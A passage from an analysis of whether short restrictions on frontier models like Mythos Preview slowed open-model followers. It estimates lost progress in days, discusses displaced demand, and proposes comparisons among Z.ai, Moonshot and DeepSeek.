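The formula used earlier for a frozen frontier implies that such short restrictions could have had little effect. Suppose every frontier company, not just Anthropic, had released nothing new for the nine weeks that Mythos Preview was unavailable to the public. A follower that normally gets a fifth of its progress from frontier models would have lost about three days, and one that gets four fifths from them would have lost about eleven. An 18-day freeze would have set either back by about a day or less. Estimates of the lag differ by months, so nobody could detect losses this small, even if followers depended heavily on frontier models.

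The effects of displaced demand would take even longer to show, because a follower has to earn revenue from new customers and then use it to build better models. If it charges a tenth of the price, it also earns less from each customer.

Later releases show no slowdown in open models' catch-up. Mozilla reported a smaller gap between open and closed models for September than Epoch AI's average for early 2026. On the index that Raschka uses, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed by less at its November release than Kimi K3 had in July. But Fable 5 had been back on sale since 1 July, so a developer without access to it in June had four months to learn from it before K3.1 Pro came out.

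A better test of displaced demand would compare followers with one another. Z.ai gained the most users in June, so if that demand brought in enough revenue to help development, its models should improve faster than Moonshot's and DeepSeek's over the next year or so. Comparing skills could test whether losing access to models for distillation slows followers down. As long as American companies sell ordinary coding help but block advanced hacking help, followers that depend on distillation should fall further behind in hacking than in coding. GLM-5.3 came out too early for the first test, and one October reading from a new index isn't enough for the second.
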